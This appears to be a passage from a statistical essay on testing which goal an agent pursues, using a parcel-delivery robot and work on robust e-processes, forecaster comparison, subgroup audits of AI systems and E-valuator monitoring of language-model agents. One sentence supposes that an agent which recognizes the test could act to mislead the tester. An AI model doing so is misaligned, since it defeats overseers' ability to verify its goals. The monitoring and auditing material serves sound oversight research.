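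*Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to explain why an unknown contamination level can require a longer interval. A short interval that is valid without knowledge of that level would also distinguish one mean with heavy contamination from a slightly different mean with light contamination. If these two cases can produce nearly the same data, no such interval exists.

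Estimating a quantity is easier than guaranteeing a margin of error for it, since an estimator can be accurate without anyone knowing how accurate it is. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) describes an estimator that adapts to an unknown contamination level while increasing the error by only a constant factor. It computes an estimate and an error interval for each candidate level, then uses the lowest level for which its interval and those of all higher levels share a common point.

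Two papers find the same gap in other settings. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study contamination that enters before measurement, so that every observation has the same instrument noise. Not knowing ε lengthens the confidence interval but does not worsen the best rate for a point estimate. If the noise level is also unknown, the interval can shrink no faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it takes at least 256 times as much data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) concludes that a substantial loss of precision is unavoidable in its setting too.

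A goal test with a nominal error rate comes with a guarantee, so it is more like the interval than the estimate. The tester has to set an upper limit on the radius using information from outside the record.

### Calibration on agents with known goals

Such information can come from an agent whose goal the tester already knows, for example because the tester trained it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, includes a method that infers how an agent plans and errs from tasks where its reward function is known, then uses this to infer its rewards in other tasks. For a goal test, the tester would train robots to deliver parcels, record their choices and measure how far these depart from model A.

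The tester can also use the same record to improve the model before setting a radius. Suppose all the delivery robots behave like the earlier cautious robot, which often waits and is 0.20 from model A. A radius large enough to include that robot would be useless if applied to both models. If the tester instead uses the measured probabilities as the new model A, a radius of 0.05 around both models gives a worst case of about 23 queries.

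Fitting β alone would still leave some misfit, as it did for the robot with the old charging routine. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a fitted β was useful for inferring the rewards of simulated people with various biases, but could not always capture a systematic bias. The radius has to cover the remaining misfit.

Measuring that misfit takes a lot of data. After 100 queries, even a robot that follows model A exactly appears, on average, about 0.04 away from it, because observed frequencies fluctuate. With three actions there are six events to check, and by Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each, about 32,000 queries keep the sampling error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. With 1,000 actions, the same calculation gives about 3.5 million queries.

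The tester can use fewer queries by checking only that the mean clipped ratio is at most 1, which is all the guarantee against wrong rejections needs. For the robot that detours at 5% of queries, this mean is 0.97 at a radius of 0.05. About 6,000 independent queries then give a 90% chance of showing, with 99% confidence, that the mean is below 1. But the result applies only to this rival goal and this situation, and the tester must check separately how the robot's choices depend on earlier ones.

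Agents that write free text have so many possible outputs that even a very large sample may not give a useful upper limit on the distance. *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for two samples of continuous data. Any 95% upper confidence limit on the TV distance that is valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. This is because two distributions can differ in details too fine for a sample of any given size to reveal.

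Lower limits do not have this problem. Inouzhe constructs one that is valid at every sample size and, in favorable cases, within about 1/√n of the true distance. With this limit, the medical profiles of two groups of hospital patients were found to be more than 0.35 apart, with 95% confidence. A tester could use it to compare two agents trained toward the same goal by different methods. If the agents are more than 2ε apart, at least one lies outside the neighborhood of radius ε around model A, whatever model A is.

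The tester can also look for evidence that a proposed radius is too small. Saha and Ramdas test a TV neighborhood against every distribution outside it, using an e-process that learns the agent's action probabilities during the test. If a robot detours 12% of the time, any valid test needs at least 177 queries on average to reject a radius of 0.05 at the 1% level. Their bound on the evidence lost while learning these probabilities implies that the average log evidence reaches the threshold by about 650 queries. If the robot detours 8% of the time, the minimum average rises to about 1,400. A radius that has not been rejected after a few hundred queries may therefore still be too small.

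Even perfect measurements describe only the agents measured. Agents that acquired goal A in some other way may have different skills or habits, or faulty sensors. An agent that recognizes the test could also choose actions to mislead the tester, and measurements of cooperative agents would not show how far such behavior can depart from the model.

If the target resembles the calibration agents as closely as they resemble one another, the chance that it is farther from model A than all of 99 calibration agents is at most 1%. This chance adds to the test's own error rate. A tester who sets α = 1% and uses the largest of the 99 distances as the radius can therefore guarantee a total error rate of at most 2%, provided that all 99 distances are known exactly.

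### Queries that separate the goals

A tester can look for situations in which the goals lead to more different behavior, instead of shrinking the radius. Suppose the battery is down to a quarter, which is still ample for the route. Model A stays the same, but a robot with goal B now goes on at 10% of queries, waits at 10% and detours at 80%. The TV distance between the models rises from 0.29 to 0.79, and the overlap limit from 0.145 to 0.395. The worst case then takes about three queries instead of 23 at a radius of 0.05, and about seven instead of 11,000 at a radius of 0.14.

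Such a situation helps only if model A remains accurate in it. A robot with goal A would also have a good reason to visit the charger if its battery were nearly empty, since it cannot deliver parcels with a flat battery. Robots with known goals should therefore face the same situations as the robot under test. The distance between the worst cases is the TV distance between the models minus the two radii, so a query that adds 0.10 to the TV distance but 0.05 to each radius leaves the worst cases as far apart as before.

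## Other ways to keep a guarantee when every model is wrong

The robust tests described so far compare a neighborhood of model A with a neighborhood of model B. The tester has to justify the radius of these neighborhoods, and the evidence concerns only the two goals being compared. A tester can also widen the alternative hypothesis, compare how well the models predict, or assume less about how the agent chooses.

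| Approach | Hypothesis tested | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One goal against everything else | The robot acts within ε of model A | Clipped ratio of the robot's estimated behavior to model A |
| Relative fit | Model A is at least as close to the robot's behavior as model B | Average difference in a prediction score |
| Bounded statistic | The robot detours at most 10% of the time | A bet that pays off when the robot detours |
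| Learned likelihood ratio | The run comes from the same source as earlier runs with goal A | Odds from a trained classifier |

### Testing one goal against everything else

Saha and Ramdas keep the TV neighborhood of model A but test it against every behavior outside it. Without a rival model to supply a likelihood ratio, the tester has to learn one from the record. Before each query, the tester estimates the probability of each action x as

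U(x) = (number of times the robot has taken x + 1) / (number of queries so far + number of actions).

The ratio U(x)/A(x) replaces B(x)/A(x), and the tester clips it at the points a and b that solve

Σ (a·A(x) − U(x)) = a·ε, summed over actions with a ratio below a, and

Σ (U(x) − b·A(x)) = b·ε, summed over actions with a ratio above b.

With these clipping points, the mean of the clipped ratio under model A plus ε·(b − a) equals 1. As in the proof for the scaled factors, this sum is an upper bound on the mean under every behavior in the neighborhood, so the product of the clipped ratios is an e-process however poor the estimate U is. If U lies in the neighborhood, the factor for that query is 1. Saha and Ramdas call the method clipped Kelly, after a gambling rule that maximizes the average log of the gambler's wealth.

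At a radius of 0.05, the first factor is 0.52 if the robot goes on, 1.11 if it waits and 5.56 if it takes a detour, because U starts at one third for each action. After a detour, U shifts toward detours, so a second detour gives a factor of 8.33 and a third gives 10. The product is then 463, and the test rejects goal A at the 1% level.

Learning U costs some evidence. After n queries with d possible actions, the log evidence is below that of the best fixed factor, chosen in hindsight, by at most

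log C(n + d − 1, d − 1),

where C is the binomial coefficient. This coefficient is the number of possible tallies, meaning the ways in which n choices can divide among d actions. The rule of adding 1 to each count gives every tally the same probability. For three actions and 100 queries there are 5,151 tallies, so each has probability 1/5,151. No fixed distribution can give the observed tally a probability above 1, so learning costs at most log 5,151, or 8.5 nats. Saha and Ramdas prove that clipping does not add to this cost, and that the bound holds for every sequence of actions. With 1,000 possible actions, the bound after 100 queries is about 330 nats, so a tester of such an agent would first have to group its actions.

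If the robot's behavior is constant and lies outside the neighborhood, the test eventually rejects. Let Γ be the smallest KL divergence of that behavior from any member of the neighborhood. As α goes to zero, the average number of queries approaches log(1/α)/Γ, the minimum for any valid test.

Behaviors just outside the neighborhood need a different method because their Γ is tiny. Saha and Ramdas add a second e-process that observes for periods of one query, then two, four, eight and so on. After each period, it selects the actions that occurred more often than model A predicts and bets, for an equally long period, that they will again be too frequent. For a fixed α, the average waiting time is of order log log(1/Γ)/Γ, and no test can improve on this order for all such behaviors. Averaging the two e-processes preserves both results and reduces the log evidence by at most log 2.

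In a simulation with four actions, clipped Kelly needed 98 observations on average to reject at the 5% level. A test built on a least favorable pair needed 195, and one built on the true behavior needed 53. The true behavior in this simulation was much easier to detect than the worst case the pair is designed for. If our robot follows model B exactly, learning can help little, because even a test built on the robot's true behavior would gain only 0.295 nats per query, compared with 0.287 for the least favorable pair. The bound on the evidence lost to learning guarantees only that the average log evidence reaches the 1% threshold by 39 queries, compared with about 16 for the pair.

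Clipped Kelly is more useful when the robot has neither goal. Suppose the robot guards a doorway and waits at 80% of queries, goes on at 10% and detours at 10%. Wald's test with thresholds of 100 and 0.01 rejects goal A in favor of goal B in more than 99% of runs. If the tester instead compares each goal with everything outside its neighborhood, the two tests reject both goals. The average log evidence reaches the 1% threshold by 15 queries for goal A and 25 for goal B.

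Testing many goals in this way does not raise the chance of rejecting the true one, because the robot has at most one of the candidate goals and only the test of that goal can reject it.

If the true goal is on the list and the tests reject every candidate, either one of these rare errors has occurred or the policy model is wrong by more than ε. If the list may be incomplete, the robot could also have an unlisted goal or no goal. Failing to reject a goal does not confirm it. The robot that picks actions at random, for example, is 0.067 from model B, just outside the neighborhood, so rejecting goal B would take about 7,500 queries or more.

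### Testing which model is closer

Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, drop the radius and accept that both models are wrong. Their null hypothesis is

ρ(Q, A) ≤ ρ(Q, B),

where Q is the true behavior and ρ is a chosen measure of distance. They call a test of this hypothesis a test of relative fit.

If ρ is KL divergence, the difference between the two sides is the drift, so the natural statistic is the average log likelihood ratio. The ordinary test rejects goal A when this average exceeds log(1/α)/n. A test of relative fit needs a higher threshold, because the average also fluctuates when neither model is right. For n independent queries, with n fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the threshold

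R·√(log(1/α)/(2n)),

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible log ratios.

For the fair coin and the models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, the average log ratio after 1,000 tosses is typically about 0.013 in favor of one model. That is nearly three times the ordinary threshold at the 1% level, 0.0046, but well below the new threshold of 0.039. The higher threshold makes the test slower. In the robot example, R is 3.95, and if the robot follows model B, the new threshold falls below the expected average log ratio of 0.80 only after about 56 queries.

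Park and colleagues apply this correction to universal inference, a method for constructing confidence sets. It estimates a model from half of the data, uses the other half to test each candidate against that estimate, and forms the set from the candidates it does not reject. If the coin is almost fair and the candidates put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 3/4, the set omits the closer candidate in roughly a quarter of large datasets, even if α is much smaller. With the correction's higher threshold, this happens with probability at most α.

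Each goal may also allow several policy models, such as a range of values for β. The tester can then fit goal B's β on the first half of the record and goal A's on the second half, and compare the two fitted models on the second half. Park and colleagues prove that this controls the error if the log ratios are bounded.

KL divergence can be an unstable measure of closeness. Suppose a coin lands heads once in a million tosses, and two models put the probability of heads at 0 and 1/2. The KL divergence from the first model is infinite because it rules out heads, so the second model counts as closer. Yet almost any sample of realistic size consists entirely of tails, which fits the first model better.

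The robot example has the same instability, but it is milder. The table gives the detour rate above which model B becomes the closer model when the robot waits at 30% of queries. A full load lowers model A's probability of a detour from 0.01 to 0.001.

| Distance | Light load | Full load |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| Hellinger | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| Total variation | 15.5% | 15.1% |

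With TV distance, the result hardly depends on the exact probability of a rare action. The test is also simple. The models differ most on detours, so the tester rejects goal A if the observed share of detours exceeds 15.5% by more than the sampling margin. This figure is the midpoint between the two models' probabilities of a detour.

The guarantee for this test is only approximate, because it covers behaviors at least three times as close to model A as to model B. For these behaviors, the test wrongly rejects goal A with probability at most α. Their detour rate is at most 15.5%. If the rate were higher, the behavior would be more than 0.145 from model A. Its distance from model B would be at most 0.29 greater than its distance from model A, and so less than three times that distance.

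For Hellinger distance, the factor in Park and colleagues' test is 1 + √2, about 2.4. *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance* (Modak, Balakrishnan and Suresh, 2025) proves a lower bound on this factor for any robust test. Park and colleagues warn that such a guarantee can be uninformative if both models are badly wrong, since every candidate may then count as close enough.

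The squared distance, Σ (Q(x) − A(x))², allows an exact test using the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by the squared differences between its probabilities and the outcome. The average difference between the two models' penalties equals the difference between their squared distances from the true behavior. In the robot example, a detour counts 6.2 times as much as a move along the route in the log likelihood ratio, but only 2.3 times as much in the Brier score. Waiting is neutral in the log likelihood ratio but slightly favors model B in the Brier score.

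Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, turn such scores into a sequential test. Let S be the total by which model B has outscored model A after n queries, and R the range of the score difference for one query. In its simplest form, the e-process is

exp(λ·S − λ²·R²·n/8),

where λ is a positive number that the tester fixes in advance. The null hypothesis is that model B has never had the better expected score on average over the queries so far. The test allows the robot's behavior to change over time and depend on its earlier actions, and the tester may stop at any point. If the robot follows model B, the test needs about 110 queries at the 1% level, even with the best choice of λ.

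Comparing forecasters on average is more useful here than comparing them at every query. Choe and Ramdas note that rejecting the hypothesis that one forecaster is always at least as good as another shows only that the other was better at some time. When two forecasters are similar, even comparing their averages takes a lot of data. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds for 25,165 baseball games, and it took about 10,000 games to show clearly that the odds were better.

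A rejection in any of these tests means that model B describes the agent better by the chosen measure, but the better model may still belong to the wrong goal. For the robot that has goal A but detours at 12% of queries, Hellinger distance and KL divergence both favor model B. For the robot with the stuck gauge, every measure favors model B.

### Assuming only an average

Suppose the tester assumes only that a robot with goal A never has more than a 10% chance of detouring, whatever it has done before. Let x be 1 if the robot detours and 0 otherwise. The factor

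e(x) = 1 + λ·(x − 0.10)

has a mean of at most 1 under this assumption, for any λ from 0 to 10. The upper limit on λ keeps the factor from becoming negative.

The same form works for any statistic with known bounds L and H and an assumed mean of at most μ₀. Other e-values exist, but a result from *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024) implies that none of them can beat every factor of this form. Arnold and Clerico (2026), in *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable*, derive the best λ against all alternatives with a mean above μ₁:

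λ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ((μ₀ − L)·(H − μ₀)).

This λ gives the highest growth rate in the worst case, which is a statistic that takes only its two extreme values.

Model B gives a detour a probability of 0.30, so λ = 0.20/(0.10 × 0.90), or about 2.22. A detour then multiplies the evidence by 3, and any other action multiplies it by 0.78. At a detour rate of exactly 10% the mean is

0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 1,

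and at lower rates it is below 1. The test needs at least five detours to reject goal A at the 1% level. If the robot follows model B, the evidence grows by 0.154 nats per query, and rejection takes about 30 queries.

This is only slightly slower than a clipped test that allows the same detours, which takes about 28 queries with a radius of 0.09 around model A and none around model B. But the clipped test also limits how often a robot with goal A may wait, while the bounded statistic allows any mixture of waiting and going on.

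The assumption is also easier to check because it involves only one number. If robots known to have goal A detour on 5% of independent queries, it takes about 280 queries on average to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10%. Estimating the whole action distribution to within 0.01 took about 32,000. However, the 280 queries establish only the overall rate, while the test requires the limit to hold after every possible history.

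A statistic can reflect the goal more directly by measuring an action's shortfall, which is how much less it is worth than the best action. Under goal A, waiting is worth 0.83 less than going on, and a detour is worth 4.23 less. The average shortfall is 0.29 under model A and 1.52 under model B. A tester could assume that a robot with goal A has an expected shortfall of at most 0.6 at every query. Arnold and Clerico's formula then gives factors of 0.75 for going on, 1.10 for waiting and 2.53 for a detour, and the test rejects goal A after about 24 queries under model B. This test needs only the limit on the expected shortfall, not the maximum-entropy assumption that the Boltzmann rule needs.

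The worst-case criterion fails if the tester has no particular rival in mind, because the rival's mean could be barely above the limit, and the best λ would then be close to zero. Arnold and Clerico therefore also study a criterion that compares each λ with the best choice for the true distribution. For the 10% limit, the resulting λ multiplies the evidence by 5.9 for a detour and by 0.46 for anything else. This λ is too aggressive for a robot that follows model B, because the log evidence would shrink by 0.017 nats per query on average. In a long test, the tester can do better by estimating the detour rate from earlier queries and adjusting λ.

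A rejection means that the robot detours more than the assumption allows. The rejection counts against goal A only if robots with that goal keep to the limit, and the robot with the stuck gauge does not.

### Searching for situations where the limit fails

If the tester chooses the queries, the limit must hold in more than the average situation. Zhou and colleagues study this problem in audits of AI systems, where the auditor looks for a kind of input on which the system performs badly. Their null hypothesis is that the system's accuracy is at least q in every subgroup that contains at least a given share of all inputs.

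The simplest e-process in their paper has the same form as the bet on detours, with wrong answers in place of detours. For q = 0.90 and a suspected accuracy of 0.70, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 3 and a right one by 0.78. The auditor may choose each subgroup based on earlier results but must then draw a case from it at random, because a hand-picked case could be unusually hard even if the subgroup meets the standard.

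In the robot example, the assumption would be that a robot with goal A detours at most 10% of the time in every common kind of situation. The tester could then look for situations with many detours without raising the chance of a wrong rejection. This assumption is stronger than a limit on the overall rate, because a robot that detours on 5% of all queries could still detour on 40% of those with a low battery.

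Finding a bad subgroup takes time, and a product that starts at the first query loses evidence during the search. Zhou and colleagues therefore start a new e-process at every query and take a weighted average of them. They also estimate the failure rate from earlier results. In their experiments, combining these two methods detected failures most often among the tests with an adaptive auditor. An auditor who already knew the failing subgroup often needed only 15 to 25 cases.

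They also applied the method to a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor was not given the accuracy of each category, but it learned to sample the less accurate ones more often.

To let an audit also end with a pass, Zhou and colleagues test a second null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy finds a failing subgroup within the first m cases and stays with failing subgroups from then on. They prove that before case m, no valid test can reject this hypothesis with probability above α, even if it is false. At most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, so running both tests requires no correction.

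A pass is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to find a failure. In the experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failing subgroup. Likewise, if a tester finds no situation with too many detours, that supports goal A only to the extent that the search would have found such a situation if one existed.

### Learning the likelihood ratio from labeled runs

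E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, does not use a policy model. It monitors a language-model agent using the scores that a second model, the verifier, gives to each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far among unsuccessful runs, divided by their probability among successful runs.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so E-valuator learns the ratio from earlier runs with known outcomes. For each step, it trains a classifier that estimates the probability g of success from the scores up to that step. If π is the share of successful runs in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

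ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

A learned ratio is not exactly an e-process. Its mean in successful runs may be above 1, and then the threshold 1/α loses its guarantee. E-valuator instead sets the threshold using a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest ratio in each run and picks a threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed it. This guarantee holds for any statistic, so a badly estimated ratio makes the test worse at detecting failures but does not cause extra false alarms.

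The experiments covered six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, with three agents. The next table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, at an allowed false alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score alone | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score, threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |
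| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A randomized version of the threshold based on 1/α, which is lower at the last step, exceeded the allowed rate on four of the six task sets, while E-valuator stayed within it on all six. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping the runs E-valuator flagged saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

For a goal test, the tester would train some robots to deliver parcels and others to keep their batteries charged, then learn the ratio from the labeled runs. Strict error rates require many runs. If nine tenths of the allowed error goes to α and one tenth to δ, as in Sadhuka and colleagues' work, a total of 1% requires at least 765 held-out runs with goal A, and a total of 5% requires at least 116. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the test never rejects.

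A well-calibrated classifier is not enough by itself. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-chance group is so much larger.

The guarantee also requires the tested run to come from the same source as the held-out runs. Suppose the tester has very many long runs from robots that follow model A exactly, and uses the ordinary likelihood ratio as the statistic. Only 0.34% of these runs reach a ratio of 100, so a threshold calibrated to 1% would be no higher than 100. The robot that detours at 5% of queries would then fail the test of goal A at least 14% of the time, as in the ordinary test. Testing a run longer than the held-out ones can also raise the error rate, because the ratio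 has more chances to cross the threshold.

Calibrating the threshold on robots with varied habits makes it more realistic, but the guarantee then holds only on average over that group. For example, 1% of the robots with goal A might have a stuck gauge. A test that rejects goal A for all of those robots, and for no others with that goal, still has a false alarm rate of 1%.
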